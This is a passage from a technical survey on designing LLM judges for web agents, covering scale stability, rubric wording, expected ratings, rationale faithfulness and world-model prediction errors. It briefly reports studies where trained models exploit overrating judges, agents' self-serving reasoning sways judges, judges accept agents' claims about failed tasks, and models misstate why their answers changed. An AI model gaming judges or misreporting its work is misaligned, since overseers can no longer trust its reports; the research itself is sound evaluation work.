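Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, ran the most systematic test of the third kind of stability. Five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, scored the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They used 16 scales, covering every combination of three features. Each scale allowed decimals (continuous) or only whole numbers (ordinal), had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, and was either signed, such as −2 to 2, or unsigned, such as 1 to 5.

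Jo and colleagues converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in exactly one feature. They also divided the range into three equal bands (low, middle and high) and counted how many texts changed band.

| Feature changed | Average shift in score | Texts that changed band |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous or ordinal | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
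| Signed or unsigned | 0.085 | 20.3% |

One change in the design of the scale therefore moved scores by about a tenth of the range and put roughly one text in five in a different band. The separate results for the two formats do not show a clear winner:

| Change | Continuous scales | Ordinal scales |
|---|---|---|
| Number of points: average shift | 0.068 | 0.128 |
| Number of points: texts that changed band | 14.9% | 21.5% |
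| Sign: texts that changed band | 24.4% | 16.3% |

Continuous scores survived a change in the number of points better, and whole-number scores survived a change of sign better.

Some of these shifts can occur even when the judge's assessment stays the same. On the ordinal scales for political leaning, "left" is the lowest of three levels but the second lowest of five, below "far left". A model that calls a sentence "left" on both scales is consistent, but its converted score rises from 0 to 0.25. Rounding can also shift scores. Switching between continuous and ordinal moved scores by 0.146 on three-point scales and 0.078 on 21-point scales. If continuous scores were spread evenly, rounding them to the nearest level would move them by an average of 0.125 and 0.0125, respectively. Rounding could therefore explain most of the shift on three-point scales but very little of it on 21-point scales.

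Jo and colleagues also do not report a second run on the same scale. They ran the three open models at a temperature of 1.0, so some of the 0.10 and the 20% must come from ordinary variation between runs, but the experiment cannot show how much.

They tried two remedies. The first was a rubric that broke each quality into several dimensions and described the evidence for each. It changed the average sensitivity to any of the three features by no more than 0.007. The second was more reasoning, which they tested on the three open models. Raising reasoning from the lowest to the highest setting reduced the average shift by 0.009 for format, 0.006 for the number of points and 0.016 for sign. The improvement was small and did not apply to every model. With Qwen3.8 27B, the share of texts that changed band when the number of points changed rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

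The task mattered much more than either remedy. Between 29% and 40% of the toxicity scores changed band, depending on the feature, compared with 13–15% for political leaning and 8–10% for sentiment. Only toxicity runs from absent to strong, while the other two run between opposites. The models put about half of the comments in the high band on signed continuous scales, but only 12–22% on unsigned ones. They apparently took 0 to mean "not toxic" even when the scale went down to −10. Progress on a task also runs from none to complete, so a judge of actions probably needs a scale that starts at zero.

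Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which scale brings models' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when the sets order the items differently or when one is consistently higher. The table compares the average human score with the average model score.

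| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but this is not evidence for using six levels, because all raters could give fractions on all three scales. A judge could answer 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100, so the experiment tested only the range of the numbers. The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 was also small, and the best scale depended on the material. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for the similarity of two sentences, and on 0–10, the worst scale overall, for the open-ended questions in MT-Bench.

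### Rewording the prompt

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares different numbers of levels. Item response theory comes from educational testing. Whether a pupil answers a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Researchers can't observe either directly, but they can estimate both from the pattern of many pupils' answers to many questions.

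Choi and colleagues replace the pupil's ability with the quality of a text, and the exam question with one wording of the judge's prompt. Their model gives the probability that text $j$ gets at least level $k$ under wording $p$:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the text, and $\beta_{pk}$ is the boundary of level $k$, the quality at which a text has an even chance of reaching that level. The number $\alpha_p$ describes how sharp the boundaries are. A text 0.5 above a boundary reaches the level 62% of the time if $\alpha_p = 1$ and 88% of the time if $\alpha_p = 4$. This generalizes the earlier boundary example, with boundaries estimated from data.

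They gave seven models the original prompt and three altered versions, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms, all at temperature zero. From the fitted model they computed two measures. Prompt consistency describes how much the judge's use of the levels varies between wordings, and they accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between texts, with the rest due to uncertainty in the estimates:

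$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j)}{\text{Var}(\hat\theta_j) + \text{E}[\sigma_j^2]},$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is the estimated quality and $\sigma_j^2$ its uncertainty. They accept values above 0.7.

For a set of dialogues, Choi and colleagues replaced the original three-point scale with five and seven points. Averaged over the seven models, marginal reliability was:

| Criterion | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
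|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coherence | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Engagingness | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

They describe the gain from five points as modest and find no consistent further gain from seven. Higher reliability does not necessarily mean better judgment, because a five-point answer gives the statistical model more information about where a text belongs than a three-point answer, so the uncertainty tends to shrink even if the judge is no more perceptive. The extra levels also did not reliably make scores less sensitive to rewording of the prompt. On naturalness, going from three to five points improved GPT-4o's prompt consistency from 0.28 to 0.15 (lower is better) but worsened that of a large Qwen3 model from 0.23 to 0.49.

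Detailed instructions helped more, lowering GPT-4o's value for naturalness from 0.28 to 0.10. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it further, to 0.01. One exception was Llama 4 Scout, whose value rose from 0.33 to 0.44 with detailed instructions alone, then fell to 0.09 with reasoning.

Jo and colleagues found rubrics useless, but they tested a different kind of stability. Clear criteria can help a judge ignore a typo without helping it convert a 3 out of 5 to a score between 0 and 20.

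### Changing the judge model

The six models that scored items for Li, Zhao and colleagues agreed with one another more on some tasks than on others. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of their average score was 0.97 for sentence similarity, 0.63 for open-ended questions and 0.57 for summaries. The human averages had a reliability of about 0.9 or higher on all three, so a group of people could still give a dependable average on the tasks where the models had trouble agreeing.

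One way to make judge models agree is to give them something concrete to compare. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the judge scores a world model's prediction against the real observation, and different judge models produce the same rankings. A judge of candidate actions has no real observation to compare against, so the nearest substitute is to define each level by something visible, such as whether a page lists prices.

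### From texts to actions

The three scale studies all scored texts, which the judge could read in full. A judge of candidate actions has to rely on a prediction that may be false and estimate how far the agent still is from its goal. The candidates also come from the same page and are often nearly equally good, so an average shift of 0.10 could easily change which one is chosen, unless all their scores shift together. That is more likely in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, where the judge scores all candidates in one reply.

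There is less evidence from agents, and it does not settle the question. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) compares ratings from an agent planner's evaluator with those from human experts, both on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ratings of a scenario's likelihood differed by 0.91 on average, which the paper counts as high agreement. But that is nearly a whole level, so the difference between neighboring levels on that scale means little in a single judgment. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) varies the number of reward levels while training a model to find the right place on a screen. Average accuracy was 65.1% with two levels, 65.2% with four or six, and 64.8% with eight. Choosing between candidate actions may be more sensitive to the number of levels than training is, but this result gives no reason to expect much from a finer scale.

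### Two, three, five or more levels

Two levels suit questions that have only two answers, such as "Would this click charge the card?" They can also be better for training. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent that writes research reports, first scored each requirement 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether a report satisfied it fully, partially or not at all. It later replaced the three values with two, because it treated the middle level as noise and aimed to stop the model from collecting rewards for half-finished work. However, an agent choosing its next click needs the middle level to tell its candidates apart.

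Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, gives a more general argument for a third level. Suppose a judge passes every answer whose underlying score is above some cutoff. If training moves all the scores 1.5 times as far from the cutoff, good answers get better and bad ones get worse, but none crosses it. The pass rate stays the same, so the verdicts don't reveal the change. A third level adds a second cutoff, which some answers do cross. Cole proves that if the scores follow a bell curve, two fixed cutoffs are enough to reveal any such stretching, and further levels reveal no more of it. In tests with seven criteria on two sets of mathematics and science problems, all 14 artificial stretches were invisible with two levels and visible with three. However, adding levels can't expose a change that raises scores on every criterion as a real improvement would, such as a more confident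 style that the judge wrongly scores as competence.

Five levels make sense when the agent often has to choose between several actions that are all on track. The reliability figures from Choi and colleagues support five levels over three, though only for dialogues. But the designer has to define more boundaries, and splitting a level can change the most frequent answer. Suppose a judge calls a page a failure 40% of the time, "just started" 30% of the time and "nearly done" 30% of the time. Failure is the most frequent level, but if the other two were merged into a single "on track", that level would be the most frequent, at 60%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) proves that the most likely score can depend on the number of levels in this way. The average is safer here. It is 0.30 when the three levels are worth 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and still 0.30 when a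 single "on track" is worth 0.5.

The argument for a scale of ten or a hundred points is that it produces fewer ties. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted less often with its choice in a direct comparison as the scale went from 5 to 10 to 100 points. But they count equal scores as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so a finer scale has an advantage simply because it has fewer ties. In data from Girrbach and colleagues, moving from a 1–5 to a 1–10 scale led all twelve judges to score the better answer higher more often, but also to score it lower more often. If a tie counts as half correct, average accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 61.0%.

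Models also tend not to use all the available scores. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, scores clustered at the midpoint and at whole numbers, even when decimals were allowed. Their comparison with human labels doesn't support a general recommendation either, since three-point ordinal scales gave the worst agreement on sentiment but the best of the ordinal scales on political leaning. This may be because the sentiment labels were fine-grained averages, while the political labels had only three categories.

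Three levels are a reasonable start for choosing among candidate actions, and five are worth testing if the judge rates most candidates "on track". A scale of 0 to 100 makes most sense when the judge compares all candidates in a single reply, or when the designer can read the model's probabilities for each number, as the next section explains.

### Wording the levels

The wording of the levels may matter more than their number. The Step-DeepResearch team observed that good rubrics often did more to bring a judge into line with human experts than a stronger judge model did. For the shopping agent, a five-level scale could read:

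| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success | The order confirmation shows the cheapest drive that meets the request |
| Nearly done | The page identifies the cheapest suitable drive, and only the purchase remains |
| Under way | The page lists suitable drives, but the agent has not compared their prices |
| Started | The page leads toward drives but does not list any |
| Failure | The page offers no way forward, or the action did something the user did not want |

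Each definition describes something a person could check on the page. Words such as "somewhat" or "mostly" would leave the judge to decide where one level ends and the next begins. The last definition also covers harm, so buying the $89 drive without comparing prices counts as a failure rather than as "nearly done".

The middle level should not also mean "I don't know". In their experiment, Jo and colleagues told models rating political leaning to use the midpoint for both neutral and unclear texts. The models put 44–67% of sentences in the middle band, compared with 19% for the human labels. Those labels described the news outlet rather than the sentence, so the gap only hints that the instruction inflated the middle band. But a score of 0.5 is hard to use if it can mean either "half done" or "no idea". A separate answer such as "cannot tell" lets the program request another prediction.

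The judge can also use a scale that contains only words, with the program assigning a number to each answer. The judge then cannot misread a zero or a minus sign. Neither Jo and colleagues nor Li, Zhao and colleagues tested word-only scales, so it is uncertain how much of the instability this avoids.

The designer also chooses the order of the questions. The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* answers whether the agent caused side effects, whether it went in circles and how well it worked before it answers whether the agent succeeded. This order is meant to make the judge consider problems before it commits to a verdict.

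A designer with recorded outcomes can test the rubric's wording against them. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) leaves the judge model unchanged and uses a program to revise the rubric repeatedly, based on a small set of trajectories with known results. It mainly aims to reduce false passes, where the judge accepts an agent's own account of a task that failed.

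### Trying a second scale

Jo and colleagues advise researchers to check their main findings on at least one other scale. For an agent, the finding to check is which action it would take. The test needs no new browsing, because the program can reuse saved predictions:

1. Save the candidate actions and predicted outcomes from a sample of decisions, say 200.
2. Score them on the usual scale and note the winner of each decision.
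3. Score them again on the same scale, with the same prompt and number of judgments, and count how many winners change.
4. Score them on the second scale, with its level values fixed in advance, and count again.

Step 3 provides the baseline that is missing from the experiment with 16 scales. Suppose the repeat run changes 24 of the 200 winners, or 12%, and a five-level scale changes 50, or 25%. The difference is 13 percentage points. Treating the two counts as independent, its standard error is

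$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \cdot 0.88 + 0.25 \cdot 0.75}{200}} \approx 0.038,$$

so the difference is more than three standard errors, and the scale itself affects what the agent does. If the second scale had changed only 30 winners, or 15%, the difference would be smaller than its standard error, and the designer could keep the simpler scale.

A large difference shows that the choice of scale matters but not which scale is better. To learn that, the designer has to check which of the two actions would have served the user in each decision that changed. The designer should start with decisions in which one scale favors "Buy now" and the other favors "sort by price".

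## Asking for reasons and reading off the score

When a judge rates "Buy now" above "sort by price", the designer can't tell why from the levels alone. Most judges therefore also write a rationale, which gives the reasons for the level. A person can check these reasons against the request and the predicted page. The agent can use them to propose better actions, as the web agent of Shen and colleagues does. Writing the rationale before the level can also improve the judgment.

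### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. If the judge writes "The user asked for the cheapest drive, and the agent has not compared any prices" before choosing a level, the model computes the probability of each level from text that includes that sentence. If the judge writes "Success" first, nothing it writes afterwards can change the level, and the most likely continuation is a defense of the purchase. The program records a success even if the judge then mentions that nobody compared prices.

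Many recent models reason privately before their visible reply, so a level at the top of the reply may still follow some reasoning. But the model writes the visible reasons below it after choosing the level, and they may differ from its private reasons.

An earlier answer can help a later one even if it is only a number. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. A valid explanation named facts that, if changed, would get the request approved. When a prompt asked one judge, Luna, whether changing the named facts would work and then asked it to rate the explanation's general quality, Luna rated a valid explanation above an invalid one about 94% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure fell to 89% when Luna rated quality in a separate call.

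### What the judge should write

In the simplest format, the judge reasons freely and then picks a level, as in the judges of Koh and colleagues and WebDreamer. This format suits any task, but the judge may never consider the question that matters. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much changing the question affects a judge's verdicts when the evidence stays the same. A program inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, and a model with 14 billion parameters judged both versions. Mohammadi measured the difference between the share of faulty runs the judge flagged and the share it flagged among the clean runs they came from. For faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, the difference was 0.69 when the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, and 1.00, the maximum, when the prompt told it to check each step. These were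 finished trajectories in a very orderly environment, so a judge of predicted outcomes is unlikely to do as well.

In *AgentOccam* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a web agent lists all the actions it considers suitable, and a judge selects one. The judge must first review why the agent has not yet finished the task, citing evidence from the history. It must then write down each action's value, risk, best case and worst case before giving the number of the action it selects. Asking for both cases gives the judge two outcomes to consider instead of a single predicted one. For "Buy now", the best case is that the $89 drive happens to be the cheapest, and the worst case is that the user overpays and the shop refuses to cancel.

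The judge raised AgentOccam's success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, from 43.1% to 45.7%. That is about 21 more tasks and, treating the two runs as independent, roughly one standard error. The success rate rose on all six groups of sites, which makes a real but small benefit more plausible. The version without a judge also proposed just one action at a time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the four headings. Because the judge returns a choice without a score, the program cannot detect when all the proposed actions are bad.

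Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, divide the assessment into separate fields. EvoBelief is an agent that tests and revises its beliefs about how an environment works. Its predictor combines the world model's job with part of the judge's, but its prompt forbids it to recommend an action. For "Buy now", it might return:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expected outcome | The shop accepts an order for the $89 drive |
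| Observable change | An order confirmation replaces the product page |
| Feasibility (feasible, blocked or unknown) | Feasible |
| Effect on the goal (advances, neutral, conflicts or unknown) | Conflicts |
| Critical unknown | Whether another suitable drive costs less |

The feasibility field records executability, or whether an action can take effect at all in the current state. A three-level judge would give 0 both to clicking a greyed-out button and to a premature purchase, although the first click does nothing and the second costs $89. The critical unknown helps the agent choose its next step, in this case comparing prices. In some environments, EvoBelief can run an experiment to resolve such an unknown, provided the answer could change its next action. The program can also check the observable change entry afterwards by comparing it with the real page.

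EvoBelief did much better than earlier agents, but its format does not explain the improvement. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also tested a version that kept the same predictor but could not use any learned rules. That version beat ReAct, an agent without this prediction step, in only five of eight comparisons across two benchmarks, two models and two memory settings.

Whatever the format, a rationale is useful for checking only if it refers to specific evidence. Suppose the world model predicts an order confirmation for the $89 drive, with the charge on the saved card:

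| | Rationale | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The agent has found a suitable drive and completes the purchase, which is what the user wants. | Success |
| Checkable | The user asked for the cheapest drive. The predicted page confirms an order for $89. No page in the history compares prices, so nothing shows that $89 is the lowest. | Failure |

The weak rationale would fit almost any order confirmation. The checkable one makes one claim each about the request, the prediction and the history, and a person can look up each claim in seconds. If the prompt asks for exact quotations, a program can at least confirm that the quoted words appear in the source.

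### Four ways to read the level

Before a model writes a level, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program can turn these probabilities into a score in four ways. It can let the model draw one level at random according to the probabilities, take the most likely level (the mode), or draw many levels and average their values, as Koh and colleagues do with 20 samples. It can also skip the drawing and compute the average directly from the probabilities. This is the expected rating:

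$$E = \sum_k p_k v_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$ and $v_k$ its level value. The levels must begin with different tokens, so designers often use single digits or letters. The program keeps only the probabilities of those tokens and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose the shopping agent has sorted the drives by price and is considering two clicks:

| Action | Success | On track | Failure | Most likely level | Expected rating |
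|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cheapest drive's page | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | On track (0.5) | 0.55 |
| Open the shop's buying guide | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | On track (0.5) | 0.30 |

The first expected rating is $0.20 \cdot 1 + 0.70 \cdot 0.5 + 0.10 \cdot 0 = 0.55$. The two actions tie if the program scores each by its most likely level, and repeating the query doesn't break the tie. With one sampled level each, the drive's page scores higher 48% of the time, the guide scores higher 6% of the time, and they tie the remaining 46%. With 20 samples each, the gap of 0.25 is about three standard errors, so the drive's page nearly always scores higher. Computing the expected ratings gives the same gap with one call per action.

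*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the expected rating, which it calls the mean, with the mode. Four judge models, GPT-4o and three small open ones, picked the better of two answers in two sets of human-labeled pairs. They scored the answers separately, scored them together or just stated a preference, each time with and without a short explanation first. According to the revised version of the study, the mean was more accurate in 42 of the 48 resulting comparisons, and all six exceptions involved small models.

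Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs in RewardBench, the larger dataset. The mean favored the better answer in 72% of those pairs. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking these ties should add $0.17 \cdot (0.72 - 0.50)$, or 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy. The measured gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the measured gain was 7.1.

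Reading the probabilities makes a long scale usable, but not necessarily more accurate. When the scale grew from 9 to 99 points, the accuracy of GPT-4o's expected rating on RewardBench fell from 88.0% to 86.7%, and Llama's stayed at 79.3%.

Like an average over samples, the expected rating can hide disagreement: an action that is certainly on track and one with equal chances of success and failure both score 0.5. The study also tested a risk-averse score, which subtracts a measure of how far the level might fall below the average:

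$$E - \sqrt{\sum_k p_k \max(E - v_k, 0)^2}.$$

The certain action keeps its 0.5, while the gamble drops to $0.5 - \sqrt{0.5 \cdot 0.25} \approx 0.15$. On RewardBench, this penalty raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. An agent that might spend money has more reason to avoid gambles than a judge of texts. However, the formula penalizes the judge's uncertainty, not harm, so it doesn't lower the score of "Buy now" when the judge is confidently wrong about it.

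When a commercial provider does not return token probabilities, the program has to sample scores instead. A majority vote over the samples is a poor substitute for the average because, as *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* points out, it treats a narrow split like a strong consensus. Combining several scores still helps recent models. Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, found that it raised the accuracy of a GPT-5.4 judge by 9.8 points, at five times the cost.

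### How written reasons narrow the probabilities

Asking the judge to reason before it gives a level and reading off the expected rating are both sensible, but the first reduces the benefit of the second. Once the judge has written "so this click does not help", it puts nearly all the probability on "failure", and the expected rating is hardly different from the most likely level. In the judgment distribution study, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

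The table shows how accurately the judges picked the better answer in RewardBench when they scored answers separately:

| Judge | Most likely score, with reasons | Most likely score, without | Expected rating, with reasons | Expected rating, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
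| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

On average, removing the reasons added 6.5 points to the accuracy of the expected rating and 1.4 points to that of the most likely score. Nearly all of the gain came from the small models. Removing the reasons made little difference to GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the study, which gained 0.6 points with the expected rating and lost 1.1 with the most likely score. But it sometimes made small judges much less accurate. When Prometheus had to state a preference between two answers in MT-Bench, the accuracy of its expected rating fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without the reasons.

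The narrowing would be harmless if every run of the judge reached the same conclusion, but different runs can produce different reasons. Suppose that half of the judge's rationales for "Buy now" mention the word "cheapest" and lead to "failure" with 95% probability, and the other half overlook it and lead to "success" with 95% probability. The program then reads an expected rating of 0.05 or 0.95, depending on which rationale came up, although the average over all rationales is 0.5. In general, the variance of a sampled level value $v$ has two parts:

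$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{E}[\text{Var}(v \mid r)] + \text{Var}(\text{E}[v \mid r]),$$

where $r$ is the rationale. Reading the probabilities removes only the first part, the randomness left after the judge has written its reasons. Here the total is 0.25 and the second part is 0.2025, so about 16 expected ratings are as precise as 20 sampled levels. A judge that reasons first therefore still needs several runs.

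Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer reasoning models. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examines questions on which human annotators disagree. The reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, so it largely determined which answer ranked first. But the model's prior leanings accounted for more than 80% of how the options were ordered. The researchers conclude that long reasoning is effective for selecting the top answer but poor for setting finely graded probabilities.

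*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep some explanation. Judges compared pairs of answers to 650 questions, and they counted as inconsistent if they changed their preference when the answers swapped places or if their preferences produced circular rankings. Judges were less consistent when they gave no explanation before the verdict, both on answers from six different models and on answers from a single model, which are harder to tell apart and more like an agent's candidate actions. More reasoning brought only a minor further improvement. These results are compatible with the judgment distribution study because they measure the consistency of stated preferences, not the accuracy of expected ratings.

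For a judge that scores one predicted outcome at a time, the option worth testing that uses the least compute is to ask for a level without reasons and average the possible levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The main alternative is to ask for a short rationale followed by a level, then average the levels over several runs. A designer who wants a rationale only for the record can read the score first and request the reasons in a second call, but those reasons shouldn't be taken as the cause of the score.

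### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A rationale is faithful if it states why the judge chose the level. Even a rationale that can be checked and is true may be unfaithful. For example, the judge may answer "failure" and correctly state that nobody compared prices, but it may have chosen that level because it gives "failure" to any prediction that mentions a saved card. It would then also reject the purchase after a proper comparison.

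Nobody can observe directly what drove a level, so experimenters change something that should not matter and watch what happens. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

where $r$ is its ranking, $X$ the texts it compares and $C$ any accompanying information that is not evidence, and if its explanations stay equally stable. Using a set of 1,000 summaries, they attached true, false or uninformative labels to the same texts. Both the rankings and the explanations shifted substantially, although the explanations were supposed to be about the texts.

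Their most effective remedy extends the idea of giving reasons before the level. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the source. The program then locks the notes, and the judge scores each text from them alone. This made judges markedly more stable than the baselines did. But stability under irrelevant labels is only a proxy for faithfulness, because a stable judge can still misreport its reasons.

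Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is particularly unreliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers altered models' private reasoning so that the models' answers changed, then asked them to explain the change. The models often gave some other explanation or avoided the question.

Stated doubts may also have no effect on the decision. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or skip difficult questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models almost never skipped, even when the penalty was so high that skipping was usually the better choice. On the hardest benchmark, a program that decided from each model's stated confidence got better results than the model's own decisions did, for all ten models. This supports using separate fields like EvoBelief's. If the judge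 writes that an action carries a serious risk, the program should act on that entry and not assume that the level already reflects it.

A second judge is a weak check on the first one's rationales if the question is too general. The three judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for having correct reasons, and these ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. *C2-Faith* (2026) found that judges overestimate how complete a chain of reasoning is when steps have been deleted from it. Judges are also much worse at locating a faulty step than at noticing that there is one.

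A better test is to change the condition cited in the judge's rationale and run the judge again. Suppose the judge scores "Buy now" as a failure in 18 of 20 runs, and the stated reason is that no page in the history compares prices. The designer adds a page to the history that shows the $89 drive as the cheapest suitable one, and changes nothing else. If the failures drop to 3 of 20, the missing comparison mattered. If they stay at 17 or 18, the verdicts depended on something else, and the rationale doesn't help predict how the judge will score the next purchase.

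### The agent's own reasons

An agent usually explains its proposals too. It might write "This is the best deal, so I will buy it" before it clicks. If the program copies this sentence into the judge's prompt, the prompt contains a conclusion that the judge was supposed to reach or reject on its own. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) varied agents' stated reasoning while keeping their actions and observations fixed, and found that this alone can undermine a judge's verdicts.

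The simplest protection is not to show the judge the agent's reasons. In EvoBelief, the model that suggests alternative actions gives a reason for each, but the predictor receives only the action, the goal, the current observation and what the program has recorded about the situation. If the agent's reasons contain a fact the judge needs, such as a price from a page the agent visited ten steps earlier, the program can pass on the page itself, so that the judge sees the price without the agent's opinion of it.

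## When the predicted outcome is wrong

A judge that never sees the agent's reasons still depends on another model's text, because the outcome it scores is a prediction. Suppose the list of drives has a "Lowest price first" link that does nothing until the shopper has chosen a capacity, but the world model predicts that clicking it will produce a sorted list with a $54 drive at the top. The judge compares this prediction with the request and gives the click a high score, so the agent wastes a step.

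### Prediction errors and judgment errors

To find out which model is at fault, a designer can have the same judge score the true outcome too. Let $J(\hat o)$ be its score for the predicted outcome, $J(o)$ its score for the true outcome, and $v$ the score the action deserves. The total error then splits into two parts:

$$J(\hat o) - v = \underbrace{[J(\hat o) - J(o)]}_{\text{prediction error}} + \underbrace{[J(o) - v]}_{\text{judgment error}}.$$

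| Case | $J(\hat o)$ | $J(o)$ | $v$ | Prediction error | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lowest price first": the world model predicts a sorted list, but nothing happens | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| "Buy now": the world model correctly predicts an order, and the judge overlooks "cheapest" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "Buy now": the world model wrongly predicts an error message, and the judge would have approved the order | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

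In the last case, the two errors cancel and the score is right by luck. A more accurate world model would make the agent perform worse here, because it would predict the order confirmation and the judge would then approve the action.

Scoring the true outcomes of all candidates requires an environment that the experimenter can copy or reset. *Web Agents with World Models* reports an early comparison of this kind on 100 WebArena tasks, in which GPT-4o had to pick the correct action out of ten. It succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% of the time when it also saw the actual page each action led to. In the other 27% of cases, either the model misjudged the pages or one page ahead was not enough to settle the choice. Prediction errors played no part because the pages were real.

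*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* separates the errors more finely, with an experiment in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment with tasks such as putting a clean plate in a cabinet. At each step the agent proposed four actions, and a trained judge, called the critic, estimated the chance of success from the state after each action. The experiment varied only the source of that state.

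| How the agent chose among its four actions | Tasks solved (of 274) |
|---|---|
| Most frequent proposal | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with true outcomes | 70.4% |

Training the world model closed about half of the gap between untrained predictions and true observations. The rest of the gap may have little to do with false predictions, because the critic also reads a list of currently available actions, which the world model does not update. When the critic got the true observation with the old list, the agent solved 65.3% of the tasks, about as many as with predictions.

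The critic also made errors when it was given the true outcomes. Across 195 pairs of actions with different estimated chances of success, it ranked only 57% correctly. In the quarter of pairs where its two values were furthest apart, it ranked 71% correctly. In 12 pairs, one action had succeeded in all three trial continuations and the other in none. The critic ranked 11 of these correctly, so its mistakes were mostly on pairs whose actions differed little in their chances of success.

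Judges can make a worse error by giving a high score to a prediction that has no real content. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains language models to predict the next observation. In one variant, a large Qwen3 model judged each prediction by comparing it with the real observation. It gave full marks to a prediction that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1 or indicate if there is anything special". The real observation listed apples, bread, knives and other objects, and the prediction named none of them. Because the judge was given the real observation, this was purely an error of judgment.

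Such errors can ruin training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 13.0% of ALFWorld tasks before training. It solved 32.6% after training with a reward based on text similarity, but only 14.5% with a judge that answered 0 or 1, and 3.6% with a judge that could give partial credit. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the partial-credit judge led to slightly better results than the 0-or-1 judge, but both led to much worse results than the similarity reward.

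A judge of candidate actions faces less of this pressure if the world model is not trained to get high scores from it, but vague predictions occur even without such training. *Web Agents with World Models* reports an analysis in which someone with a computer science background sorted 50 faulty predictions by type. In 42%, the world model had invented content, such as products the shop did not sell. In 26%, it was wrong about how part of a page worked. Another 24% were correct but too general to be useful, so a judge that only looked for false claims would miss them.

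### Replacing the prediction with other text

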